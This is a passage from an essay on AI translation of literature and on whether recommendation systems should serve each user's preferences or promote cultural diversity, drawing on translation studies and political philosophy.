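The AI did much worse when the target language wasn't English. In a side study, five readers compared translations of two novels into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese, and preferred the human version in 103 of 111 passages. In Polish, the AI wrote the equivalent of "posthumous press articles" where the human translator had used the ordinary word for an obituary. The study is too small to establish how large the gap is, but it is more relevant than the English result to whether AI can bring Portuguese novels to Poland.

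Every automatic quality measure the researchers tried scored the AI translations above the human ones, but readers preferred the human ones. Amazon's automatic check may be better than these measures, but readers may still not enjoy a book that passes it. Amazon says that customers give its AI translations more than four stars on average. Those customers chose to buy a labelled AI translation, and their stars rate the story as well as the prose.

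### Creativity, and what editing can restore

Earlier systems were far worse. In *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (2022), professional translators preferred human versions to Google Translate's 84% of the time. The most detailed study of editing machine translations, *Creativity in translation* (Guerberof-Arenas and Toral, 2022), compared three versions of a Kurt Vonnegut short story in both Catalan and Dutch: one translated by professionals from scratch, one by software trained on novels, and one by professionals who edited the software's draft. Each professional translated one half of the story and edited the other, so differences in skill between translators would largely cancel out.

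Experts marked 185 places in the story where a routine translation wouldn't do, such as puns, idioms and cultural references. Reviewers who didn't know the origin of each version then counted "creative shifts", meaning solutions that depart from the original wording. They also gave points for errors, more for serious ones, and for especially good solutions. The score is

100 × [shifts / 185 − (error points − praise points) / 2,548]

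where 2,548 is the number of words in the story. The human Catalan version had 82 shifts, 31 error points and 5 praise points, which gives 44.3 − 1.0, or 43. The machine version had 15 shifts and 416 error points, which gives 8.1 − 16.3, or −8.

| | Human | Edited machine draft | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan creativity score | 43 | 33 | −8 |
| Dutch creativity score | 41 | 25 | −7 |
| Catalan error points | 31 | 66 | 416 |
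| Dutch error points | 75 | 221 | 528 |

Editing removed most of the errors, but the edited text was still worse than the human translation, even though the same people produced both. Editing didn't reliably save time either. The Catalan translators spent 16% less time editing than translating, while the Dutch translators spent 16% more. Gerrits and Guerberof Arenas cite several other studies in which edited texts stayed closer to the machine's draft in grammar, meaning and style than fresh translations did. A better draft from a 2026 model would leave fewer errors to fix, but editors might also find it harder to depart from.

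Readers noticed less than the reviewers did. In *To be or not to be* (2024), Guerberof-Arenas and Toral gave these texts to 223 people. The 103 Catalan speakers found the human version significantly more engaging than the edited one. The 120 Dutch speakers scored the edited version slightly higher, though the difference was small enough to be chance, and scored Vonnegut's English highest. Many Dutch people read novels in English for pleasure, so they can choose the original over a translation.

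In an eye-tracking pilot with the Dutch texts, Gerrits and Guerberof Arenas found that readers paid attention to the difficult parts longest in the human version and least in the machine version. They suspect that the extra attention reflects enjoyment, but this is still a guess because the pilot had only eight participants, two per version.

Some evidence suggests that newer AI still translates less creatively than humans do. A team that included Kyo Gerrits tried ChatGPT with different instructions and settings and found that just asking it to translate "creatively" worked best. That prompt beat the translation program DeepL in Spanish, Dutch and Chinese, but ChatGPT still scored consistently below human translators.

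### Bento boxes and good gravy

A defender of cultural diversity may not want a high creativity score, because the formula rewards departures from the original. In 1813, the German theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher wrote that a translator can move the reader towards the writer or the writer towards the reader. In 1995, the translation scholar Lawrence Venuti gave these approaches their current names, foreignisation and domestication. Domestication adapts a text to the language and customs of its new readers, while foreignisation keeps some of what makes it strange to them. Venuti favoured foreignisation, and objected that fluent translations into English hide a book's foreign origin.

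An English translation of a novel set in Osaka might include the sentence "She rinsed the bento containers and left them by the sink." A bento is a Japanese packed lunch. The domesticated version, "She rinsed the plastic containers", reads smoothly but loses the sign that the kitchen is in Japan. The two wordings come from a book in Ferstler and colleagues' experiment, where the published human translation had "plastic containers", the AI had "bento containers", and readers preferred the AI's wording. Under the 2022 scoring method, keeping "bento" would count as a reproduction and get no points.

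A literal translation doesn't always preserve what is foreign about the original. In the Vonnegut story, a character exclaims "Good gravy, no!" The Dutch software produced "Mooie jus, nee!", which means "Nice gravy, no!" A Dutch reader learns nothing from this about how Americans talk. Both reviewers corrected it to "Goeie grutten", an old-fashioned Dutch exclamation that literally means "good groats". Similarly, an AI translation of a French novel kept the Latin phrase *manu militari*, which French speakers commonly use to mean "by force". An English-speaking reader found it out of place and preferred the human translator's "roughly shoved by a man in uniform".

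Machine translation seems to err towards the literal. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) compared translations from English into 54 languages and found machine translations significantly more literal than human ones, although recent models had closed much of the gap. In *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (2026), Griebel and Underwood trained a program to distinguish novels written in English from translated ones by grammar alone, then ran it on translations of 106 novels. It rated 28% of human translators' paragraphs as closer to original English than to a translation, compared with 21% of Google Translate's and 15% of those by TranslateGemma, a small Google model. By this measure, human translators domesticate more than machines. The program learned from English novels published between 1800 and 1930, so it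 may penalise modern prose.

Under the preference target, whether to keep "bento" depends on which version a given reader would enjoy more, and because AI translation is so cheap, a service could in principle offer both. If the service judged enjoyment by pages read, it would probably drift towards the wording that slows readers down least. The pluralism target gives a reason to keep "bento", since a translated book that could be set anywhere adds less to the variety of what people read. But if unexplained terms drive most readers away, the book does little for Japanese culture abroad, and the pluralism target would then favour the smoother version or a short explanation in the text.

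### A poor translation or none

Guerberof-Arenas and Toral also interviewed the nine professional literary translators who had translated or reviewed the Vonnegut story. They said the machine's draft confined their thinking, which one compared to wearing a corset. Some feared that a bad translation would misrepresent the author to readers who had no way of knowing. Another objection was that a translator who leaves the hard passages to a machine is "just the editor" and loses the part of the job that makes it worth doing.

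The usual reply is that most books will never get a human translator. *Machine Translation of Novels in the Age of Transformer* (2020) suggested machine translation for new or little-known authors who can't pay for a human translator, and some translators interviewed for it agreed that a machine version could be better than nothing, for example in Catalan. One author who uses Kindle Translate told Amazon that it let her offer her books in languages she couldn't otherwise afford.

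Both sides can be right about different books. If a publisher would have paid for a human translation, the AI version replaces a better text and takes work from a translator. Otherwise, readers gain a book and no translator loses a commission. The two cases are hard to tell apart, especially because cheap AI versions may lead publishers to pay for fewer human translations. Amazon allows only one translated edition of a book per language in its Kindle store, so a later human translation would have to replace the AI one.

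The access argument is strongest for small languages, but current services do little for them. Kindle Translate does not translate from or into Catalan, Danish or Polish. YouTube covers more languages but warns that its dubbing may have trouble with dialects and idioms, which are often what a regional culture most wants to keep. Clarke and colleagues consider human translation essential for literature and call for more public funding for it, including fair pay for translators. This funding would help the books that funders choose but leave most others untranslated.

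The experiments can't show how much those other books would gain from AI, because every experiment compared machine translation with human translation. For a Danish novel that no foreign publisher wants, the relevant comparison is with no translation. Testing that would mean using AI to translate a random half of a group of such novels, then counting how many readers finished them and checking whether any publisher paid for a better translation.

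## The case for serving each person's own preference

A bookshop that guarantees a little-known Danish novel a place on its front page uses space that could have gone to a book the customer was more likely to enjoy. Defenders of serving each person's own preference think the customer has a claim to that space. They argue that people know best what they enjoy, that a service owes its users loyalty, and that neither governments nor platforms should favor one way of life over another.

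### The listener as judge

Economists use the term consumer sovereignty for the idea that consumers' choices should determine what gets made and sold. The idea makes sense even if people sometimes choose badly, as long as anyone who overruled them would usually choose worse. That is easy to believe about music. A woman driving home from a night shift may want a song she has heard hundreds of times. A ministry that sets a quota knows nothing about her shift, and she is the one affected if the quota leads to a song she doesn't want.

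Experts also have less to correct in matters of taste than in other fields. A patient who refuses antibiotics may be wrong about what the drug would do, but someone who enjoys a ballad is hardly ever wrong about enjoying it. People can, however, misjudge what they would enjoy, and they can't choose a work they have never come across. The argument is therefore strong for trusting a person's judgment of works they know, but much weaker for any particular ranking of works they don't.

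### Loyalty and covert steering

People who consult a doctor or a lawyer generally assume that the adviser is on their side. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) ask what people should assume about AI assistants, which can appear to serve the user despite built-in conflicts of interest. Aguirre, Reiner and colleagues, in *AI Loyalty by Design*, propose that where people need high loyalty, a system should primarily and openly benefit its end users, or at least disclose the conflicts it can't avoid.

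Suppose a service adds three Welsh songs to a list headed "Made for you" in order to support Welsh music. The listener will assume the service chose them because it expected her to like them. A label such as "Includes new music from Wales" would remove the deception, but Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, doubt that disclosure is enough. Users need time, attention and skill to judge what a company discloses, and another service to switch to if they dislike it. Users may also never see the options that the software passed over. The paper covers AI agents that shop or make bookings for people, and is most concerned with finance and health, where a bad choice does more harm than a poor song recommendation, but its point about unseen options applies to any ranked list.

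What a duty of loyalty forbids depends on how loyalty is defined. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) describes such duties in other areas of law as obligations to refrain from self-dealing. Under that definition, Spotify's practice of boosting a song in return for a commission looks suspect, but recommending a Welsh song that earns the company nothing extra does not. Genasci Smith and colleagues go further and ask companies to act in the user's best interests within the task the user has delegated. Under that standard, recommending a song the listener would enjoy less might be a breach, regardless of who gained from it.

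Opponents of the pluralism target need this stronger duty to rule it out, but the duty is harder to justify for a business that deals with several parties. The LPE Project's *When All You Have Is a Fiduciary* uses the example of eBay. A lawyer can refuse to represent both the buyer and the seller, but an online marketplace has to deal with both. A streaming service also stands between two parties, listeners and musicians. If a listener would enjoy two songs equally, loyalty to her doesn't settle which musician should get the play.

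### Neutrality between ways of life

Perfectionism, in political philosophy, is the view that some activities and achievements are good in themselves, whether or not anyone wants them, and that the state may promote them for that reason. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, rejects it as a political principle. He imagines people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. They know they may have religious and cultural commitments, but not which ones. If they agreed on an official standard of excellence, their own way of life might rank low under it, and they might lose some of their freedom. Rawls thinks they would refuse that risk and choose equal liberty for everyone.

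He writes that one person's work is very often clearly superior to another's, but he objects to the state using such judgments to decide who gets liberty or money.

On this view, people may join together to support an opera house, just as they might support a church. Citizens may also agree to tax themselves for it, for any reason, as long as nobody pays without consenting. But the state may not use opera's intrinsic value to justify a subsidy that imposes significant expense on people who get no comparable benefit. It may subsidise opera if doing so helps to secure equal liberties and advances the long-term interests of the least advantaged.

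A law that made streaming services promote French songs on the grounds that they are better than English ones would fail this test, but a law that helped a poor linguistic minority take part in public life might pass. Rawls therefore rules out one justification for the pluralism target, but not the target itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) describes a stricter kind of neutrality, under which the state may not favour one disputed way of life even as a means to a neutral goal such as civil peace. That version would threaten many more cultural policies.

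Some people in the current European debate also fear that officials will choose people's culture for them. When the European Commission published its discoverability study, Szczepanski (2026) warned in a headline in *Discoverability* that Europe risked "regulating citizens' cultural choices".

The argument applies less clearly to a company acting on its own, because Rawls is concerned with the coercive power of the state. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* discusses a related argument by the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who starts from the idea that coercion needs a moral justification and that political power is always coercive. A recommendation doesn't coerce the listener, since she can skip it or cancel her subscription. A legal quota does coerce the company, but the listener can still skip any song the company recommends to meet it.

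Many defenders of neutrality argue that a state fails to respect a citizen as an equal when it treats her idea of a good life as mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes commitments that are central to a person's identity from peripheral ones, and the argument from respect is much weaker for the peripheral ones. Most musical preferences are probably peripheral. Adding three Welsh songs to someone's playlist doesn't imply that her life is misguided, although a devout family might feel differently about songs that mock its religion.

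A ranking also cannot be neutral in its effects, because some song has to come first, and a score based on past plays tends to favour what is already popular. A platform can at most be neutral in its reasons, by aiming only at each user's enjoyment. The philosopher Joseph Raz, whom the encyclopedia quotes, objects that strict neutrality would threaten the survival of "many cherished aspects of our culture". A defender of neutrality can accept this prediction and reply that people should be free to abandon a tradition.

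### Cosmopolitans and two kinds of diversity

People who want to preserve minority cultures often argue that everyone needs to belong to a particular cultural community to flourish. Jeremy Waldron questions this in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), using the example of the novelist Salman Rushdie, who calls himself a mongrel. As Sax summarises the argument in *Introduction* (1992), trade, empire and migration have already mixed the world's cultures, so a mixed life may be the only appropriate response. On this view, someone who retreats into a traditional culture undergoes "an artificial dislocation from what is actually going on in the world". Waldron adds that those who want to protect such communities often ask outsiders for subsidies as well as to be left alone.

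The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues in *The Case for Contamination* that individuals, rather than nations, tribes or "peoples", are the proper object of moral concern. On this view, a teenager in Cardiff who listens only to Korean pop lacks nothing she needs, and a recommender that pushed Welsh folk songs at her because she lives in Wales would be assigning her a culture.

This seems right about the teenager, but outsiders can easily misjudge what a life that mixes cultures means to the person living it. Sax describes a Canadian case in which Cree people tried to stop a power company from building roads and dams that would have ended their hunting and fishing. The court found that their culture was no longer distinctive enough, citing their modern homes, telephones and Kentucky Fried Chicken. Marie Deveney, who wrote about the case, replied that insiders often see a distinct and lasting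 culture where outsiders see only assimilation. A Cree listener's listening history might likewise be full of American pop even though Cree songs matter a great deal to her.

In *The Fate of Culture*, the economist Tyler Cowen defends cultural trade by distinguishing diversity within a society from diversity between societies. When one society sells an artwork to another, he argues, people in the receiving society have more to choose from, but the two societies become more alike. Cowen cares more about the wider choice, because it frees people from "the tyranny of place". The world of 1450 was very diverse in some ways, he writes, but hardly anyone could benefit from that diversity.

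Entropy shows when Cowen's argument works. Suppose two countries of equal size each play only their own style of music. Entropy is 0 bits within each country and 1 bit across all plays. Trade then leads both countries to split their listening evenly between the two styles. Entropy within each country rises to 1 bit, while entropy across all plays stays at 1 bit. Everyone has more variety, and no style has disappeared. The four listeners who ended up with only jazz and rap also each had more variety, but folk and metal lost their audience. Cowen's argument is much stronger when trade spreads styles than when it eliminates them, and a recommender can do either.

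Cowen offers evidence that trade often helps local art. Domestic music had 96% of the market in India, 81% in Egypt and 73% in Brazil when he wrote. The Inuit of Canada made little large-scale sculpture until an outsider introduced them to soapstone carving in 1948, and the income has since helped them maintain many of their traditional ways. But he was writing in the era of CD superstores, so his market shares can't show what recommenders do. He also accepts that globalisation will destroy some irreplaceable small cultures. In Tahiti, for example, people have neglected or abandoned traditional arts such as making fine bark cloth.

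*Rootless Cosmopolites of the World, Unite!* (2003), a review of Cowen's book on the subject, only partly endorses it because the book never defines globalisation or cultural diversity. In a passage from the book reproduced on the quotation page *parochialism*, Cowen concedes that some provincialism among artists and audiences can be good for the arts. If so, adventurous listeners partly depend on other people having narrower tastes.

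### Clicks, answers and second thoughts

What people want can mean what they click on, what they say they want, or what they would endorse on reflection. Someone might click on a dating show, say in a survey that she prefers documentaries, and decide the next morning that she should have gone to bed instead of watching anything.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare a streaming service to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may have loved them, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away. In their model, each user has an impulsive side, which reacts only to the item at hand, and a reflective side, which thinks ahead. The reflective side decides whether to open the service and, when impulse doesn't take over, whether to continue. They treat the reflective side's interests as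 the person's real ones.

Suppose a viewer sits down to watch a series. Each episode is worth v = 3 to her for as long as she still wants to watch, and each costs her W = 1 in other things she could be doing. After each episode, there is a probability q = 0.5 that she still wants more. There is also a probability p that the episode pulls her straight into the next one without a decision, perhaps with a cliffhanger. On average,

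episodes watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the episodes she wants to watch, and the second covers those she watches after she has had enough.

| Pull of each episode (p) | Episodes watched | Net value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

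If a service tested stronger and stronger cliffhangers on a viewer, her viewing would triple, and each test would look like a success until she suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the content's pull to keep watching (p) varies, engagement peaks exactly where the net value to the user reaches zero.

Suppose the service had instead found a series that held her interest for longer, so that q was 0.8 and p was 0. She would again watch five episodes on average, but the net value to her would be 10 instead of 1. Average session length can therefore be the same for a viewer who had a wonderful evening and one who regrets most of it.

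In the model, even a company that wants only to make its users happy goes wrong if it learns only from their behaviour, and so would an independent browser plug-in that re-ranked items on the user's behalf. But if nothing in the catalogue has much impulsive appeal and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best possible result.

Kleinberg and colleagues present a theoretical model and do not measure how much viewing people regret. The model may also give too much weight to people's reflective preferences, since some people say they regret an evening of television because they think they ought to. Regret about how much someone watched also has little to do with where the programmes came from. A viewer might regret six episodes of a Danish drama and be glad of two episodes of an American sitcom. The gap between engagement and wellbeing is a good reason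 to improve the measure of preference that a system optimises, but it isn't by itself a reason to preserve cultural diversity.

### Tastes that the recommender helped to form

Reflection is also less of a safeguard if circumstances have shaped what people want. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour to illustrate adaptive preferences, which shift to fit what a person can get without the person choosing the change. The fox's contentment is poor evidence that he is better off without grapes. Someone who has tried both options has learned something, so their preference deserves more weight.

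The fable of the fox and the grapes doesn't fit streaming perfectly, because Welsh songs are in the catalogue and anyone can search for them. A listener who has never come across one has no opinion of Welsh music, so she hasn't talked herself out of liking it. The fable would better fit a Welsh speaker who looked for new bands, found few recommendations, and concluded that Welsh pop wasn't for her.

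A harder problem arises if the recommender creates the taste it serves. A listener might come to love either fado, a Portuguese style of song, or techno after 20 hours of hearing it. If one service plays her fado, a year later she loves fado and skips techno. If another had played her techno, she would have ended up skipping fado. Either service could truthfully report that it gave her what she wanted, so the goal of serving her preference can't determine which service she should have had. If she would be equally happy either way, choosing fado for cultural reasons doesn't override any preference of hers.

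How often this happens is uncertain. Knight's simulation assumes that exposure builds taste, but Porcaro and colleagues found only weak evidence that four weeks of listening to electronic music made people more open to it. Defenders of the preference target can also point out that parents, friends and radio stations have always shaped people's tastes, and that an adult's tastes still count. They are right, but this protects only the tastes people already have and doesn't help a service decide which new ones to encourage.

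*Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* argues that people can fully evaluate their own values and beliefs only if they can compare them with those of other cultures. If the same is true of artistic taste, anyone who thinks AI should serve the preferences people hold on reflection already has a reason to want some variety. People would need only enough variety to make a comparison, which is much less than a permanent quota.

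### Better measures and more control

One response to these problems is to measure wellbeing better. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people after a session whether they were happy with how they spent the time. Surveys produce far less data than behaviour does, so the researchers would use them mainly to check when engagement is a reliable guide. In their model, if satisfaction falls as sessions get longer, the content probably appeals strongly to impulse. A service could also ask people how long they want to spend. The viewer in the table wanted two episodes on average but watched five when p was 0.75, so she regretted three. Minimising regret would be a poor goal in itself, because someone who never opens the service has no viewing to regret.

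Another reply is to let users set the target. Some platforms already let people put break reminders in their feeds, and a music service could offer settings for more songs in Welsh, fewer hits or more surprises. This fits all three arguments for the preference target, since the listener decides, nobody steers her covertly, and the service favours no way of life over another. It could also work in practice, since in the test that Side-Line reported, a recommendation tool returned more local songs after they were added to the list it was given.

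However, people who have never come across a style are unlikely to look for a setting that gives them more of it. Creative Australia found that about half of keen listeners don't consider whether an artist is Australian, which suggests that many would leave a "more local music" setting alone. A service could instead ask every user once whether they want more local music, with no answer selected in advance. That would reach far more people than a setting in a menu, and those who said no would have made a real choice.

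### How much variety people would choose

Many people want to be surprised, so serving their preferences includes giving them variety. Even a listener who doesn't ask for surprises may benefit if the service sometimes experiments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she hears ten unfamiliar songs and enjoys each 0.2 units less than a familiar one, a total loss of 2 units. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance they introduce her to a style that adds 0.1 units to her enjoyment of every later song. Over the next 1,000 songs, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10 units, five times the loss. Over the next 100 songs, it is only 1 unit, half the loss.

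A service that judged its results after a year might therefore offer her much more variety than one that judged them after two weeks, even if neither aimed at pluralism. Anderson and colleagues found that Spotify users with the most diverse listening were less likely to leave. This suggests a commercial reason to judge results over the longer period, although the finding is only a correlation.

The same calculation shows the limits of a richer preference target. If the ten songs come from a tradition that only one listener in a thousand would grow to love, the expected gain over 1,000 songs is 0.1 units, and the loss is still 2 units. Even a service using the richer target would recommend that tradition to almost no one except people with some connection to it. When a listener has given a style a fair trial and still dislikes it, the service should stop playing it to her.

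Even with better measures of each person's wellbeing, aggregate diversity can still fall if everyone is delighted by the same discoveries. People not yet born have no listening history, so a target based on current users ignores what they might have wanted to inherit.

People can have preferences about which music survives as well as about what they listen to themselves. The woman driving home from her night shift may be glad that Wales has a living music scene and still not want to hear it in the car. Her playlist can leave that music out, but the scene's survival depends mostly on what thousands of other people play.

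## The case for making cultural diversity a goal

The woman driving home is glad that Wales has a living music scene, but a recommender that learns only from what she plays cannot take that into account. Defenders of the pluralism target think such a system should aim at more than each listener's enjoyment. They argue that people need real options to choose from, that a culture is an inheritance, that individual choices can destroy something most people wanted to keep, and that groups have a claim to be seen and heard.

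### Options worth choosing from

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a society needs different "experiments of living", because people learn the worth of a way of life by trying it. He took the idea that people need both freedom and "a variety of situations" to develop from the German scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt. Mill worried about conformity as well as the law. He wrote that even in their pleasures, people chose "only among things commonly done", until they had only customary inclinations.

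A recommender trained on what most people play could have a similar effect without forbidding anything. But Mill's argument is hard to use in support of a quota. He thought people develop their judgment only by making choices, and a listener who lets a service pick ten songs makes no more of a choice when the songs are varied than when they are similar. He also treated tradition as evidence about how to live, which each person should test and may reject. His argument supports making unfamiliar works easy to find and understand, but it doesn't justify special protection for a tradition that people have tried and rejected.

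The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka argues that freedom means choosing among options, and that a person's culture both supplies those options and makes them meaningful. He calls culture a "context of choice". In a passage quoted in The Walrus, a Canadian magazine, he writes that people become aware of their options, and of what they signify, through language and history. Becoming a Welsh-language songwriter, for example, is a real option only if other people understand Welsh and think songs in it are worth writing.

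Kymlicka also argues from fairness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010) explains. Nobody chooses to be born into a minority, and a state can't be neutral between languages because it has to run its schools and offices in at least one. Members of the majority get easy access to their own culture by luck, so Kymlicka thinks they should share the burden of giving minorities comparable access.

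The political theorist Brian Barry objects that culture affects which opportunities people want to take, not which ones they have. On this view, a Welsh speaker can type a band's name into a search box as easily as anyone else. Defenders of minority rights reply that an opportunity also depends on how hard it is to take. If an English speaker hears songs she likes as soon as she opens the app, while a Welsh speaker has to search for an hour, their opportunities aren't equal. In *Exposure diversity as a policy goal* (2012), the legal scholar Natali Helberger makes a related point about media in general, citing a growing body of research on the gap between the variety media supply and the variety people encounter.

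Kymlicka's argument supports access to one's own culture, which is a much narrower goal than cultural diversity. It implies that a Welsh speaker should be able to find Welsh songs, but not that a listener in Madrid has any reason to hear them. A recommender could fully meet the Welsh speaker's claim while playing each group only its own music.

### Living cultures and their dissenters

Preserving a culture requires deciding what belongs to it. Jeremy Waldron, who defended living with a mix of cultures, warns that protecting a culture may favour one supposedly pure version and leave it less able to adapt. He thinks people need cultural materials, but these don't have to come from a single cultural structure. The Bible, Roman mythology and the Grimms' fairy tales have all influenced American culture without belonging to one structure.

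Kymlicka agrees that cultural materials can come from anywhere, but argues that they become meaningful to people only once they enter a shared vocabulary, usually in a shared language. He thinks minority rights should let members of a minority continue their practices for as long as they wish, not freeze those practices in place.

The labels a service chooses to promote can affect how a musical culture develops. If it boosts songs tagged "traditional Welsh folk", a rapper who performs in Welsh is left out, and musicians have a reason to stick to older styles. Boosting songs in Welsh whatever their style excludes Welsh artists who sing in English, but it seems much less likely to discourage musicians from trying new styles.

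Protection can also strengthen a group's leaders against dissenters within the group. Kymlicka defends external protections, which a minority claims against the wider society, but not internal restrictions, which it claims against its own members. Requiring a service to make a religious minority's music easy to find would be an external protection, while allowing the minority's elders to remove songs by its gay singers would be an internal restriction.

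The two can be hard to separate in practice. If the elders decide which songs count as the community's music, they can exclude the gay singers from the boost without removing any songs. Caitlin Tom, who studied how national museums in Canada and the United States represent indigenous groups, argues that institutions should respect how groups define themselves, respond to what they ask for, and allow for disagreement within them. A recommender could apply this by letting many musicians and listeners label the songs, instead of one official body.

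### An inheritance held in trust

In the essay "Can a Liberal State Support Art?" (1985), the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin tried to justify public support for culture without ranking people's ways of life. He agreed with Rawls that a government may not fund a Titian on the grounds that looking at paintings is a better use of time than watching football. As The Other Journal's *Art in Public* (2009) reconstructs it, his argument runs roughly as follows:

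1. A culture has a structure, rather like a language, made up of the shared conventions that allow people to find value in a painting or a song.
2. People are better off with a rich structure than with a poor one.
3. Everyone benefits from a rich structure, including people who never visit a gallery.
4. Justice requires each generation to leave the next a fair share of resources, so people should leave the structure at least as rich as they found it.
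5. The state may enforce that duty, and may therefore subsidise the arts if subsidies work.

The comparison with language shows why a complete catalogue might not be enough. A streaming service could keep every Welsh song ever recorded, but if nobody in 2080 could understand the words or notice when a singer was playing with a convention, listeners would miss most of what made the songs worth hearing.

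Dworkin wanted the state to protect a culture's structure, not any particular content. His view fits well with a rule that gives new work in many languages and styles a chance to find listeners. It fits a 30% quota for French recommendations only if the culture would otherwise lose something that other works couldn't replace.

The philosopher Harry Brighouse objects that nobody can say in advance which works will enrich the structure, so a citizen can reasonably doubt that the promised benefit will arrive. A service can count a song's plays this year, but it can't predict the song's influence in 2080. This is a serious problem for a subsidy to one opera house, but less serious for a policy of keeping many traditions in circulation, because people who can't tell which traditions their grandchildren will value have a reason to keep a wide range.

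Critics also point out that Dworkin appeals to a cultural structure everyone shares but defends subsidies only for high art. A defender of diverse recommendations can easily drop that restriction, since pop songs and television series are part of the structure too. It is harder to show that everyone benefits from making that structure richer. Someone who expects to be happy listening to techno all her life may not accept that a richer supply of folk music makes her better off.

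### Whether diversity matters apart from people

One could avoid that difficulty by claiming that diversity is valuable even if nobody benefits. The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought an obscure mathematical proof, an atonal sonata and an endangered species could all have such value. He hoped to persuade an "indignant taxpayer" who believes people should pay for public projects only in proportion to what they get out of them. But that taxpayer can agree that the sonata is valuable and still refuse to pay. Richard Manning, another philosopher, suggests rejecting the taxpayer's principle instead, because justice doesn't require that people benefit from each thing their taxes fund.

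Manning seems right about taxes, but his reply doesn't show that diversity has value of its own. If a style of singing had no singers, no listeners and nobody who would miss it or might one day want it, it is hard to see why a listener should give up even one song for its sake. Valuing diversity for itself also doesn't clearly favour designing a recommender around it. On this view, diversity grows out of many free choices, so any outside attempt to steer it becomes suspect, as Helberger argued in *Diversity by design* (2011). The case for a pluralism target is stronger if it rests on benefits to people, including people not yet born.

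### How a scene can end when nobody wants it to

Suppose 1,000 people listen to pop in a small language. Each could switch to English-language playlists and gain €1 of convenience, and no single departure would affect the scene. If they all left, however, the musicians would give up, and each of the 1,000 people would lose something worth €2 to them, such as the annual festival or new songs for their children. One listener's results look like this:

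| | The other 999 stay | The other 999 leave |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | €0 | −€2 |
| She leaves | +€1 | −€1 |

She is €1 better off leaving, whatever the others do. The same is true of everyone else, so they all leave, and each ends up with €1 − €2 = −€1, a combined loss of €1,000. This happens even though nobody misjudged their own taste or was tricked. A recommender that gave each of them exactly what they preferred would only have sped up the result.

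The scene in this example is a public good. In *Neutrality, Cultural Literacy, and Arts Funding*, the philosopher Jack Hume (2024) defines a public good as something that, once it exists, nobody can keep others from benefiting from, and where one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Clean air is the standard example. People have an incentive to let others pay for a public good, so it may disappear even though everyone wants it.

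The example applies to a real scene only if people value the scene's existence more than the convenience of leaving, and enough people do. If losing the scene cost each of them only 50 cents, they would all be 50 cents better off after it ended. If only 300 of the 1,000 would miss it, their combined loss of €600 would be smaller than the €1,000 that the whole group gained by leaving.

Each listener must also think that her own departure is unlikely to end the scene. If she thought it would do so with probability p, she would expect to lose €2 × p by leaving, so she would stay if p were above one half. The scene must depend on people listening, not just on grants, and the listeners must be unable to agree among themselves to stay or pay. The €2 is the hardest part to establish, because people can easily say they would be sorry to lose something without giving anything up.

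Even if all these conditions hold, it may not be best to keep everyone listening. If the scene can survive with 600 listeners, the other 400 can leave and gain €400 in total without making anyone worse off. If €500 in grants would keep the musicians going without an audience, everyone could leave and pay 50 cents, and each would be 50 cents better off than if they had all stayed. A recommender is a better tool than a grant if musicians need listeners as well as money. It is also the obvious tool if people leave only because the service is bad at finding songs in their language, since fixing that would remove the €1 gain from leaving without making anyone hear a song they didn't want.

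The philosopher Jonathan Quong doubts that the arts are public goods, because a library or an opera house can charge at the door. A streaming service can also shut out anyone who doesn't subscribe. Hume replies that activities with private benefits can still produce a public one. Train passengers pay for their own journeys, but everyone in the city breathes cleaner air if fewer people drive.

The public good Hume has in mind is cultural literacy, or having the concepts and references to make sense of people unlike oneself. Ralph Ellison's novel *Invisible Man*, for example, can give white readers some sense of a black man's life in the United States under segregation. People who never open a novel may still benefit when their neighbours understand them better.

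Others object that schools and travel also teach people about one another. Hume answers that the arts need only be one of several effective means. That is a fair defence of arts funding in general, but a recommender would still have to be effective itself. Listeners may learn very little about Senegal from a playlist that adds a Senegalese song between two American ones, with no translation or explanation.

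### A claim to be seen and heard

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argues that people form their identities in dialogue with others, so they depend on other people's recognition. If a society ignores the members of a group or presents a demeaning picture of them, they can suffer real damage. Taylor therefore sees the survival of French in Quebec as a shared good that deserves protection, and he supports policies meant to ensure that future generations still identify as French speakers.

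Recognition, like commonality, requires an audience outside the group, whereas Kymlicka's argument does not. Recognition also depends on how a service presents a group's artists, not just how often it recommends them. A service that often recommended Cree musicians, but always in a playlist of ceremonial drumming, would make them visible while giving a narrow picture of who they are.

One objection comes from a liberal theory of democracy. Helberger explains in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* that, under this theory, nobody should deliberately exclude an opinion, but nobody has a right to an audience, and a service may rank ideas by their popularity. She is writing about news, but the objection is at least as strong for songs.

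Despite this objection, there is still a case for the more modest goal of giving new work a hearing. In her 2011 article, Helberger notes that the amount of media makes it harder for speakers, especially minorities, newcomers and less familiar names, to reach interested people. A service could respond by showing each new song to, say, 2,000 people who might like it before letting popularity affect its rank. This would weaken the feedback loop for new songs, though it would not guarantee them an audience.

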